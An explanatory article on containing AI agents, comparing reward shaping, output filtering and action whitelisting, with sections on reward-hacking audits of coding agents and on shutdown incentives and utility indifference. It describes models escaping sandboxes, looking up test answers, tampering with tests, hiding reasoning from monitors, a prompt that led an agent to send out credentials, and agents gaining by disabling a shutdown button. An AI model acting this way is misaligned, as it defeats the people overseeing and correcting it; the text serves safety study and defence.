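# Reward shaping, output filtering and action whitelisting as ways to contain AI agents

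## What containment means for an AI agent, and where the three safeguards act

An AI agent is a model, today usually a large language model, that works in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again. Most of its actions are tool calls, which are requests to other software to run a command, read a file, fetch a web page or write to a database. Developers want to contain agents because a mistake may delete a folder or send a document to the wrong place, rather than just produce a bad answer as a chatbot's would. Containment means keeping an agent's effects on the world within set limits, whatever the agent is trying to do.

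Developers commonly use three safeguards. Reward shaping adds terms to a model's training reward to steer what it learns. Output filtering checks an agent's text or proposed actions and blocks any that look harmful. Action whitelisting allows an agent to take only the actions on a list. Some of these safeguards work only if the model has learned to behave well, while others can work even if it has not. Much of the disagreement about containing capable agents comes from this difference.

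### The agent loop and a running example

*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) treats the model inside an agent as a policy, the rule by which the agent picks its next action from what it has seen so far. Each action changes the state of the environment, and the agent observes part of the new state before choosing again. Judging an agent's safety therefore requires checking whether the whole sequence of executed actions stayed within the limits, not just whether a single reply is acceptable, as with a chatbot.

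One example is a coding agent that was rewarded during training whenever a program passed its test suite, a set of automatic checks. The agent has a shell (a command line), a repository (the folder that holds a project's code and its history) and access to one package index, a server for downloading ready-made software libraries. A user asks it to fix a bug. The agent runs the tests and sees two failures. It opens the file named in the error message, changes a function and runs the tests again. One test still fails because a library is missing, so the agent downloads the library from the index and runs the tests a third time. All the tests pass, and the agent stops.

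Nothing went wrong there, but the same tools could cause problems. The agent could earn the reward without fixing anything by changing the tests instead of the code. A careless shell command could wipe the repository. A package could contain malicious code, and a network connection used to download software may also allow data to be sent out.

### Three points at which a safeguard can act

Reward shaping acts earliest, during training. If the developers of the coding agent subtract from its reward each time it edits a test file, training is less likely to produce a policy that edits test files. The reward is no longer used once training ends, so when the agent works on a user's repository, the penalty affects its behavior only through the changes it made to the policy.

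Output filtering acts after the agent has produced an output and before that output takes effect. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the agent generates an action and a separate module checks it against a set of rules, blocking any action that breaks one. The rules may be keyword lists, text patterns or a trained classifier, a model that sorts items into categories. A filter on the coding agent might hold back any command that appears to delete files in bulk.

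The last point is between the request for an action and its execution. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the program around the model puts each requested tool call through a series of checks. According to Anthropic's documentation, the first checks are hooks, small programs that users can supply. A hook can block a call, but even if it approves one, the rules that deny actions or require a person's consent still apply. A whitelist at this point might let the example agent run the tests, edit files in the repository and contact the package index.

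In an agent, output filtering and action whitelisting act at nearly the same point, since the output most worth checking is often a proposed action. By default, a filter allows anything it does not identify as harmful, while a whitelist blocks anything it does not identify as permitted. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) also distinguishes between checks on content and checks on execution. Most guardrail products check content, such as toxic text or signs of an attack in the input, whereas an execution check examines the model's proposed actions before they can alter a company's systems.

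### Behavioural safeguards and environmental controls

A behavioural safeguard relies on the learned behaviour of a model, either the agent or a model that judges it. An environmental control is a limit that software or hardware enforces and the agent cannot change, such as a network rule or a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system, isolated from its host machine).

Reward shaping is entirely behavioural. A filter built on a classifier is also behavioural, even though it sits outside the agent, because the classifier learned its task from examples and makes errors of its own. Safeguards are commonly sorted by when they act, which makes this easy to miss. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) correctly separates safeguards that developers build into a model's parameters from external ones that monitor and control it in use. It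 places content filters in the external group, alongside sandboxing, which means running an agent's code in an isolated environment with restricted access to files, network and other systems. This grouping by timing doesn't distinguish a learned classifier from a network rule, which involves no learning. Filters that consist only of fixed rules are a middle case, because they don't depend on any model's behaviour but do depend on whether their author foresaw the form a harmful action would take.

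Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering article that Willison (2026) noted as newly published on 30 May 2026, is organised around this contrast. According to the article, training, instructions and classifiers shape what an agent tends to do, while the environment sets what it can reach. If passwords and access keys never enter the sandbox, neither a user, an attacker nor the model itself can extract them from it.

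Anthropic uses the word containment only for limits of this second kind and contrasts them with supervision, in which a person approves actions one by one. Supervision worked less well than the company had hoped. Users approved roughly 93% of the permission requests that Claude Code showed them, and the more requests they saw, the less attention they paid to each.

The narrower usage makes sense because reward shaping works by changing what the agent tries to do. If containment has to hold "whatever the agent is trying to do", then reward shaping is not strictly containment. It can make the agent breach its limits less often, but it cannot set those limits.

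Environmental control also reveals little about the agent itself. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a blocked action doesn't show that the model is well behaved, and that safety assessments seldom count blocked attempts. A coding agent that has never left a strict sandbox may have tried to every day. Bengio and colleagues note that a sandbox also rules out tasks in which the system has to act directly on the world. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes the same trade-off between safety and usefulness for runtime rules in general, since stricter rules stop more harmless but unusual actions.

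### Three different things called a whitelist

Suppose the developers want the coding agent to contact only the package index. They can put a list of allowed addresses in any of three places, and people call it a whitelist (or allowlist) in each case.

Developers can write the whitelist into the agent's instructions, the text that the model reads before it starts. Despite its name, this is a behavioural safeguard, because it relies on the model following the list and no mechanism checks the agent's actions against it. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of people who build software-engineering agents, one participant described how this can fail. An agent had started several thousand sub-agents to share its work, and their contexts, the text that a model can take into account at one time, overflowed. The sub-agents lost their instructions and deleted the user's home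 directory. This is a single recollection that nobody appears to have verified, but the mechanism is plausible and involves no hostile intent, since a model can't follow an instruction that has dropped out of its context. The study recommends enforcing high-risk limits below the level of the prompt.

The developers can instead put the list in the program that runs the agent. The program checks each requested call against the list and blocks any call that isn't on it. Anthropic's documentation on permissions states that Claude Code, not the model, enforces such rules, and that instructions affect what the model attempts but not what the program allows. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes prompting, which lowers the rate of violations, from a tool whitelist, which removes whole categories of action.

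A check of this kind constrains even an agent that ignores its instructions, but it has two limits. First, a rule about shell commands matches the command as the agent wrote it. The same software can often be run with a different command, so Anthropic warns that the rule is not a security boundary around that software. Second, the agent must not be able to change the list. Claude Code saves some approvals in a settings file inside the repository where the agent works. It treats that location as protected, but one of its modes skips permission prompts even for changes there, and Anthropic advises using that mode only on isolated machines.

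Finally, the operating system or the network can enforce the list. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, the operating system applies the sandbox's file and network limits to every shell command and every process the command starts. All network connections must pass through a proxy, a relay outside the sandbox that controls which domains they can reach. If a script deep inside a downloaded package tries to contact an address that is not on the list, the connection fails, however the command was worded. It also matters who can edit the list. Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, lets a company's administrators set a domain list that replaces any list a user has configured, so users cannot widen it.

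Only the program's check and the system's rule constrain an agent that ignores what it has read, and each covers only certain routes. Guidance from the University of Vermont explains that Claude Code can reach the same files through its built-in file tools or through the shell. Permission rules govern the file tools, while the sandbox governs what shell commands do once they run. Anthropic confirms that a sandbox entry forbidding access to a file does not stop the built-in reading tool. An administrator who has blocked only one route may well believe, wrongly, that the file is safe.

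### Who or what causes the harm

Anthropic's May 2026 article sorts the risks by source. A user may misuse the agent out of malice or carelessness, for instance by running a destructive command without understanding it. The model may misbehave by taking a harmful action nobody requested. An outsider may hijack the agent through the tools, files and web pages it reads, typically by prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material the agent will process.

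Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer obvious mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, including ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. It has seen its own models escape a sandbox to complete a task and search a repository's history for the answers to a coding test.

| Source of harm | Reward shaping | Output filter | Action whitelist outside the model |
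|---|---|---|---|
| A user misuses the agent | Can train refusal of openly harmful requests | Catches recognisable harm; has little to go on when the request looks routine | Holds regardless of who asked, but leaves every listed action open to misuse |
| The model misbehaves | Aims at this directly; success depends on what training taught | Catches what its rules or its classifier recognise | Caps the damage; does not stop the example agent from altering tests that it may edit |
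| An outsider hijacks the agent | Can train resistance to planted instructions, without a guarantee | Can inspect incoming material as well as proposed actions | Cuts off unlisted tools and destinations |

The sources can combine. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like ordinary work but included a step to send credentials to an outside address. Claude carried it out in 24 of 25 attempts. The researcher was playing an outside attacker, but the instruction came from a legitimate user, so defences that look for departures from the user's wishes had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic would have stopped the attack. That is a fair reading of this case, though in another case data left through a domain that the whitelist properly allowed.

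### The older distinction between ability and motive

The distinction between limiting an agent and influencing its behaviour is older than language-model agents. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a similar one in *Superintelligence* (2014), between capability control and motivation selection. An EA Forum entry describes the first as restricting what an AI can do and the second as restricting what it wants to do. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the book, lists the main forms of capability control: boxing, which minimises the AI's contact with the outside world; stunting, which limits its faculties or its information; tripwires, which shut it down if it crosses some boundary; and incentive methods, which arrange its surroundings so that cooperating is in its interest.

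The incentives on that list may include a system of rewards, which can confuse readers who come from machine learning. Bostrom's incentives act on an AI that already has goals and don't change those goals, whereas a training reward helps form the policy. Reward shaping is therefore closer to motivation selection, while whitelists and sandboxes derive from boxing.

Early proposals for boxing were far more restrictive than anything now in use. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom examined an "Oracle AI" that acts on the world only by answering questions, and found even that hard to control. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy defined containment as the barriers that stop an unsafe AI from falsifying tests, acquiring resources, hiding copies of itself or breaking into other computers. They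 saw containment as a way to test an AI of at least human ability in a laboratory while its developers worked on more lasting properties, such as corrigibility, an agent's disposition not to resist being corrected, changed or shut down.

Babcock and colleagues also graded containment by how burdensome it is. Heavy containment might reduce an AI's output to a few yes-or-no answers. Light containment covers virtual machines, firewalls and software sandboxes, which is roughly what Anthropic described in 2026 for products that people use every day. Babcock and colleagues thought light measures were unlikely to hold a superintelligent system, and reported that every major sandboxing or virtualisation product they examined had had critical vulnerabilities within the previous two years. Defining an environmental control as a limit that the agent is "not able to change" therefore assumes something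 about the agent's skill, and that assumption may hold for one model but not for its successor.

Other researchers worked on the agent's incentives or on finding its faults. Nate Soares and co-authors studied whether designers can give an agent goals that create no incentive to prevent or cause its own shutdown. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and co-authors studied when uncertainty about what a person wants gives an agent a reason to let that person switch it off. Yangjun Ruan and co-authors built a test in which a language model emulates the tools an agent calls, so that testers can find dangerous behaviour without real consequences. None of them proposed an output filter or an action whitelist in this work.

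## Reward shaping: what changing the reward can and cannot prevent

In the strict sense, "reward shaping" means adding terms to the reward that help an agent learn faster without changing the best policy. Developers of language-model agents often use the term loosely for any change to the reward, including penalties meant to change the best policy. The distinction matters for containment because strict shaping can't permanently discourage a dangerous action, and a penalty only lowers the reward for taking it.

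### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Reinforcement learning usually models an agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The best policy has the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

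Rewards are often rare. The coding agent, for example, may get no reward until the whole test suite passes, so developers are tempted to add smaller rewards along the way. If these are badly chosen, the agent may pursue them instead of the goal. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) describes a boat in a racing game that sped in circles collecting power-ups instead of finishing the race.

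Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out what form an added reward must take to avoid this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be high for states close to the goal. A move from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Whatever numbers the designer picks, adding F leaves the best policy unchanged. To see why, follow an agent through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and add up the discounted extra rewards:

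[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with the matching term in the second, and the same happens between each later pair of neighboring brackets. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. If the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's score therefore shifts by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same.

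Ng and his co-authors also proved the converse, that apart from rescaling the whole reward, any other kind of added term may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the decision process. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extended the result to the full set of transformations that preserve the best policies in a given task.

Suppose the developers use a potential to keep the coding agent away from an unsafe state, in which it has altered the test files. They give that state a potential of −20 and every other state 0. Suppose also that fixing the bug honestly earns an average reward of 6, because the agent sometimes fails, and that altering the tests earns 10. Ignoring discounting, the agent loses 20 when it enters the unsafe state and gets 20 back when it leaves. Altering the tests therefore still earns −20 + 10 + 20 = 10, so an agent that preferred to do it before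 the developers added the potential still prefers to.

Discounting doesn't stop the agent from recovering what it loses by entering the unsafe state. It loses 20γ on entering, and if it leaves one step later it gets back 20, which is also worth 20γ after discounting. If it stays, it gets back 20(1 − γ) per step, which adds up to the same discounted total. The agent fails to recover the loss only if the task ends in the unsafe state and the developers leave that final potential at −20. The extra term is then a real penalty, and the theorem doesn't cover it.

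Many learning methods estimate how much each action is worth in each state and update those estimates with experience. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that a learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that has no extra rewards but starts with estimates based on the potentials. A potential of −20 therefore amounts to an initial guess that the state is bad, which the learner can correct through experience.

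Strict shaping speeds up learning but cannot contain an agent. In practice, training stops well before the agent has found the best policy, so a bad enough initial guess might keep it from ever trying the unsafe route. But longer training or better exploration would wear away that protection.

### Penalties and the chance of detection

An added reward term changes what a fully trained agent does only if it changes which policy is best. Some proposals do this carefully. Utility indifference, for example, adjusts an agent's objective so that the agent has no preference about being shut down. The usual method is cruder and subtracts a penalty whenever the agent misbehaves.

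In the same example, the safe route is worth 6 and the unsafe route 10. Suppose a monitor detects the unsafe route with probability d, and each detection subtracts c from the reward. The unsafe route is then worth 10 − dc on average, so the safe route is better only if 10 − dc < 6, or dc > 4. If the monitor catches half of all cases (d = 0.5), c has to exceed 8. If it catches one in ten (d = 0.1), c has to exceed 40, and at one in a hundred it has to exceed 400. Training favours policies with a higher average reward, so it pushes the agent towards the better-paid route even if the agent never does this calculation, as long as it tries both routes often enough.

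Developers choose the penalty c, but the detection probability d depends partly on the agent. With c = 10 and d = 0.5, the expected penalty is 5 and the deterrent works. Suppose the agent then finds a less conspicuous way of altering the tests, which the monitor catches only one time in ten. The expected penalty drops to 1. Even if concealment takes effort worth another 1, the unsafe route nets 8, against 6 for honest work. The penalty deters the conspicuous misconduct but leaves the less conspicuous version as the most rewarding option. Any fixed penalty weakens in this way when an agent becomes harder to detect, whether or not the agent "intends" to hide.

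Many language models write out their reasoning before acting, and developers can have a second model check that text for signs of cheating. Rogero notes that if developers make the second model's verdict part of the training reward, models may learn to obscure their reasoning while continuing to cheat.

Raising c also makes honest work less rewarding, because monitors sometimes flag it. If the monitor does so with probability f, the honest route is worth 6 − fc. Deterrence then requires c(d − f) > 4, which no penalty can satisfy if f is as large as d. With d = 0.1 and f = 0.08, c must exceed 200. At that level both routes are worth less than zero, so the agent does best by declining the task.

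### Why blocking an action can beat penalising it

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) sets out a research programme that relies heavily on reward modelling. People give feedback on what an agent does, a model learns from it to predict what they would approve of, and the agent trains on those predictions. But the programme also includes side-constraints, which block some actions outright.

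An agent adds up its rewards over time, so a large gain later can outweigh a large penalty now. Suppose the coding agent loses 40 for altering the tests, but doing so lets it pass every later task in the same repository, each worth 10. After five tasks, it has gained more than it lost. Leike and colleagues add that errors in the agent's model of the world can make this worse, since an agent that overestimates the later gain may accept a penalty larger than the gain it actually gets. Blocking the action prevents it regardless of how much the agent would gain or expects to gain.

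The main drawback of blocking actions is that people have to know which ones can lead to unacceptable outcomes, whereas with a reward they only have to recognise a bad outcome when they see one. Leike and colleagues suggest learning the constraints from feedback too, with other agents' help if necessary. That would reduce the burden on people, but a learned constraint is again a behavioural safeguard. Blocking's advantage over penalising is most secure when ordinary code does the blocking.

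Blocking also has an advantage in timing, because feedback on an agent's behaviour comes only after the outcome. To discourage something the agent has never done, the reward model has to be accurate about situations the agent has never visited, and machine-learning models are least reliable in unfamiliar situations.

### When the stated reward is the wrong one

The reward itself is often inaccurate. Reward hacking means scoring well on the stated reward in a way its designers did not intend, and Leike and colleagues divide it into two kinds. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a mistake in what the reward measures, for example by writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. In reward tampering, it interferes with the process that computes the reward, for example by changing the program that runs the tests. A more accurate reward can reduce gaming but does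 not help against tampering. To prevent tampering, developers need environmental controls that protect the scoring software.

An experiment with Atari games, which Leike and colleagues reproduce from earlier work, shows an agent gaming its reward. The researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent on it from scratch. During training, the agent's score from the reward model rose while its real game score collapsed. When people kept giving feedback during training, they could correct these loopholes as the agent found them.

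Most known cases of reward hacking have been harmless. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines when reward hacking would become harmful. One of its examples is a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. The agent is rewarded for having few outages and for passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. The designers could patch the reward against this trick, but there are too many possible tricks to list beforehand.

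In the formal version, a true reward r* expresses what the designer wants, and the agent maximises a stated reward r̂ that only approximates it. V₀ is the highest true reward a policy can achieve without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. A robot with random, untrained controls, for example, falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. V̄ is the true reward a highly capable agent achieves when it maximises an arbitrary reward unrelated to the designer's wishes. Marklund and colleagues expect V̄ to be far lower than V₀, because such an agent would rearrange the world to suit a meaningless goal. A catastrophe is any result with a true reward below a threshold V†, which lies between V̄ and V₀.

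Their first theorem gives the least information that r̂ must carry about r* if the agent is to stay at or above the threshold:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

I is the mutual information in bits, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward whose average is V̄. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two coins differ when their chances of heads are the two given probabilities. p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome.

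The factor 1/p arises because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable. Any single safe outcome might prove unattainable, so the reward in effect has to list alternatives. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the list needs about a million entries. Marklund and colleagues suggest that for a coding agent, a single outcome might take terabytes to specify, and the list might need millions or billions of them.

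That conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. With V† at 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 at 0.01 and p at one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. D grows only with the logarithm of how rare safe outcomes are, so the bound reaches terabytes only if safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare. A small bound would mean only that the theorem gives no particular cause for alarm, and a small dataset might still not be enough.

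The theorem also assumes that the reward depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent got there, and that the designer fixes it once, before the agent learns about its environment. It assumes that the agent knows that environment and picks the policy that scores highest. Finally, it assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, unrelated to what is attainable, so knowing that one outcome is bad gives no information about any other. This last assumption is the hardest to accept, since anyone who dislikes one blackout dislikes nearly all of them. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes that share a value, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the required information stays large if the outcomes in a group tend to be attainable together. That theorem still assumes that knowing the value of one group gives no information about another.

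They name two mitigations. The first is to limit the agent's capabilities, by keeping its policy close to the model it started from or by stopping training early. A third theorem supports this by showing that, however little information the designer supplies, the agent does better than V₀ with some stated reward and some limited degree of optimisation. The theorem doesn't specify that degree. The second mitigation is to keep updating the reward while the agent works, by watching it and letting it ask questions. Inverse reward design, in which an agent treats its stated reward only as evidence of what the designer wanted, comes from a similar worry.

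Today's agents mostly run with frozen parameters, and Marklund and colleagues leave open the question of when such systems are safe. Their result is best read as a warning about where more optimisation leads if the reward stays fixed. It is of little use for judging how present agents behave, but there are measurements of that.

### How often coding agents hack their rewards

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper by Alibaba's Qwen Team, lists several shortcuts available to coding agents. An agent may change the tests, their expected outputs, or the settings of the program that runs them. It may also find the published fix on the web or in the repository's history. Most of the recent measurements concern agents looking up the fix, because popular benchmarks consist of real bugs that somebody has already fixed.

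*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, June 2026), published by the coding-software company Cursor, reports the best-known audit. An auditing model read 731 trajectories, the complete records of what Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, did on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. It was also given each problem, but not whether the attempt had passed. It classified 63% of the successful solutions as having retrieved the known fix rather than derived it. In 57% of all trajectories the agent found the fix on the public web, and in 9% it searched the repository's history for it.

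Jain then reran the benchmark with the history removed and network access limited to a list of package registries. Two other groups made similar comparisons on the same benchmark.

| Model | Source | Score, open environment | Score, isolated | What the researchers closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Jain | 87.1% | 73.0% | History and most of the network |
| Composer 2.5 | Jain | 74.7% | 54.0% | History and most of the network |
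| Qwen3.8-27B | Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE* | 65.0% | 50.0% | History and outgoing traffic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) | 57.5% | 50.6% | Later history only |

Opus 4.8's score dropped much less than you might expect from the 63%. The model looked up the fix for roughly 55 of every 100 tasks but lost only 14 points when it couldn't, so it probably didn't need the shortcut for most of those bugs. The audit should be read with caution because a model did the judging and Cursor sells a rival model, Composer 2.5, although the company reported a larger drop for its own product than for Anthropic's.

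Jain also concludes that newer and more sophisticated models hack far more, partly because Opus 4.6 lost less than one point under isolation. But *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* reports that the same model lost nearly seven points when only the history was pruned. Prompts may account for some of the difference. In that paper, two Qwen models scored 17 and 21 points higher when told to inspect the repository's history than they did on the pruned version, and Jain found more hacking attempts when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping. Rogero finds that the wider evidence on whether more capable models hack more is mixed, with one benchmark showing that they hack less.

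Liu and colleagues, who cite the Cursor study, ran 60 trials and found hacking in 19 of them by default and in none after they isolated the environment.

Other audits found much lower rates. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents a family of open models, reports that another model reviewed 500 passing runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and flagged 24 (4.8%), all from 10 of the 89 tasks. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports 324 wrong fixes among 5,016 trajectories in one training dataset, and 9 among 384 rewarded attempts in another. Models also made all of these judgments.

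Opportunities for hacking are more common than these figures suggest. Liu and colleagues checked 17,861 training tasks that had passed the usual validation and found that a plausible but wrong patch still earned full reward on 5,351 of them (about 30%). An agent that explores widely in training could find many of these flaws.

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested whether models look for the answer even when there is none to find. Nine models each made three attempts at 20 hard tasks from large open-source projects, in a sandbox with no network, no later project history and no permission to edit files. Nearly every model tried to recover the answer at some point, mostly on the hardest tasks and typically after honest work had stalled. Some went on to search the rest of the file system.

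Gui chose the tasks because they were likely to provoke hacking, so the result can't be generalised to ordinary work. Some behaviour in the most severe category, such as listing installed software, may also be innocent. Gui thinks the habit is a shortcut that models learned in leaky training environments. That is plausible, but the study didn't train any models to test it.

Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a training run whose SWE-bench Pro score jumped by 20% over a weekend, with no matching gain on other benchmarks. The company traced the jump to a reward hack. But EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that small Qwen 3 models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers prompted them to look for exploits. Training on tests therefore does not always lead to reward hacking, at least in models of that size.

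Asking a model not to cheat doesn't reliably work either. Rogero reproduces a 2025 test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which a model hacked in 80% of runs with the original prompt. The rate was 70% with an instruction not to reward hack, and 95% with an instruction to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended. These rounded figures may come from small samples, so the differences between prompts may mean little. But no wording brought the rate close to zero.

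### Whether learning to hack leads to other misbehaviour

A model that learns to cheat on tests may also learn to behave badly in other situations, which would be a more serious problem than the cheating alone.

According to Rogero, Anthropic researchers reported in November 2025 that learning to reward hack drastically increased other unintended behaviour, including deception, disrupting monitors and sabotaging safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the misbehaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. This is a problem for containment because agents do the complex tasks, and developers who tested only the chats would have thought the misbehaviour was gone.

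*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar result from a separate test. Misalignment scores rose clearly at about the point when models began to hack, and did not rise in runs where models never learned to hack. This is a correlation across training runs, but the timing makes a connection likely.

The most promising remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. This does not limit how often the model hacks, but a model that hacks is then following instructions rather than breaking them, so training is less likely to reinforce a general habit of breaking rules. In *Shallow Beliefs*, inoculated models scored about as well on alignment as models that had never learned to hack.

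How the model gets the message also seems to matter. The same researchers trained a model on synthetic documents meant to instil the belief that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour. The model professed this belief much more often than before, even under adversarial questioning, but according to the paper's title, this did not inoculate it. Evidently, a model can express an opinion about hacking in conversation without that opinion determining what it learns from its rewards.

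Nobody understands well why inoculation prompting works, and Rogero points to gaps in it, citing *Conditional misalignment* (2026). *Conditional misalignment* warns that common remedies can hide misalignment behind contextual triggers, so that a model behaves well until something in its context triggers the misbehaviour. The developers of inoculation prompting recommend it as one layer among several. Rogero reports that penalising known patterns of hacking during training also helps but doesn't eliminate the problem.

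### What training can reach that a list cannot

Despite these weaknesses, changing the reward has advantages that filters and whitelists lack. It acts before deployment, so every copy of the model has the improvement, including copies that customers run without any other safeguard. It also adds no expense or delay at run time, because it doesn't require a second model or a separate check.

Reward shaping also applies to behaviour that no rule lists. The coding agent must be able to edit files, and a whitelist that permits editing allows both honest corrections and code that recognises the test inputs. Leike and colleagues hope that a reward model can learn such distinctions from examples, much as image classifiers learn visual categories that nobody can define precisely. They also show that a suitable reward exists in principle, because if the agent has any acceptable way to behave, a reward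 given only for acceptable histories makes such behaviour optimal. It remains open whether people can supply enough feedback for a model to learn that reward, and whether the learned reward would work in new situations.

Better rewards have already made a measurable difference in a narrower setting, coding. Liu and colleagues took 4,889 tasks whose tests had accepted wrong patches, strengthened the tests, and trained one copy of a small model with the old tests and another with the new ones. By step 250, the copy trained with stronger tests had mastered 29% of its training tasks, against 41% for the other, because false successes no longer counted. But it scored 59.1% on separate problems after 200 steps, while the other copy scored no higher than 55.5% in 350 steps. These scores measure coding ability rather than restraint, and most of the study's comparisons rest on a single training run.

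## Soares and colleagues: making an agent indifferent to being shut down

A shutdown button lets people stop an agent whose reward has failed to make it behave as intended. The button helps only if the agent doesn't interfere with it, but an agent rewarded for finishing its task usually gets less reward if it is shut down, so it has an incentive to prevent shutdown. The shutdown problem is to design an agent that pursues its task competently, stops when people tell it to, and does nothing to prevent or provoke that instruction.

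In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person who watches over an AI with a finger on a detonator. The explosives don't make the AI safe, because it can try to gain control of them or of the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to whether they go off, so that it would have no reason to try.

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, including Armstrong, described an agent that accepts correction, doesn't deceive its programmers, repairs or reports broken safety measures, and stays correctable as it changes. Shutdown is a crude form of correction, but it is simple enough to model exactly. Making a weak agent stop at the press of a button is easy, but it becomes a problem once the agent is capable enough to consider disabling the button or talking people out of using it.

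### Why a naive goal gives a reason to disable the button

The programmers have a goal for normal operation, U_N, which may contain mistakes, and a second goal, U_S, which rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two into a single goal U that meets five requirements:

1. If someone presses the button, the agent has a reason to shut down.
2. The agent has no reason to prevent a press.
3. The agent has no reason to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
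4. The agent has a reason to build other agents, including its own successors, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise the agent maximises U_N.

In the model, the agent takes a first action, a₁, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and then takes a second action, a₂, which may be to shut down. The chance of a press can depend on a₁, and the agent takes this into account when it chooses a₁.

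The agent can gain by disabling the button if the goals are combined in the obvious way, which is to score it by U_N if nobody presses the button and by U_S if somebody does. Suppose finishing the task is worth 10 points, shutting down after a press is worth 1, and the chance of a press is 0.3. The agent averages 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 7.3 points if it leaves the button alone and 10 if it disables it. It would therefore give up as much as 2.7 points to disable the button, even if it had no desire to survive.

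Raising the reward for shutdown helps only up to a point. If disabling the button reduces the agent's reward by 1, disabling it yields 9, while leaving it alone yields 7 + 0.3c, where c is the reward for shutting down. The agent disables the button whenever c is below about 6.7. But if c is 20, leaving the button alone yields 13 and getting it pressed yields close to 20, so the agent has a reason to cause its own shutdown. Soares and colleagues prove both results for their model in general. They consider the second result dangerous too, because an agent that can't reach its own button might do deliberate harm so that people press it.

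A payoff of 10 for shutting down would balance the two outcomes here. But if an unexpected success then raised the value of carrying on to 50, the agent would again have a reason to stop anyone from pressing the shutdown button.

### The indifference correction

Utility indifference recalculates the balance for every first action. The agent's goal becomes

U = U_N if nobody presses the button
U = U_S + f(a₁) if somebody does

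with the correction

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

where E[… | …; a₁] is the average the agent expects in that case after taking a₁. The first term compensates the agent for what it would have earned without a press. The second cancels what it expects to earn from shutting down. In the example, f = 10 − 1 = 9. Shutdown is then worth 1 + 9 = 10, leaving the button alone yields 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 10, and disabling it also yields 10, minus whatever the disabling costs. If it costs anything at all, the agent leaves the button alone.

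After a press, the agent still shuts down, because the correction depends only on the first action and is by then a constant that doesn't affect which option is best. Before the agent knows whether the button will be pressed, the average of U is E[U_N | no press; a₁] for either outcome, so the probability of a press drops out of the calculation. Soares and colleagues show that the agent therefore has no reason to accept even a small loss of U_N to change that probability.

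### What the correction fails to protect

The same cancellation also removes the agent's reason to keep the shutdown mechanism working. Suppose the mechanism needs maintenance that lowers the agent's score by 0.1. Whether or not anyone presses the button, the agent scores 9.9 if it does the maintenance and 10 if it lets the mechanism decay. Making U_S assign −1,000 to a press that fails to stop the agent would not help, because the correction would rise to 1,010 and the total would still be 10. The agent would also dismantle the button if the parts were worth 0.1 to its task.

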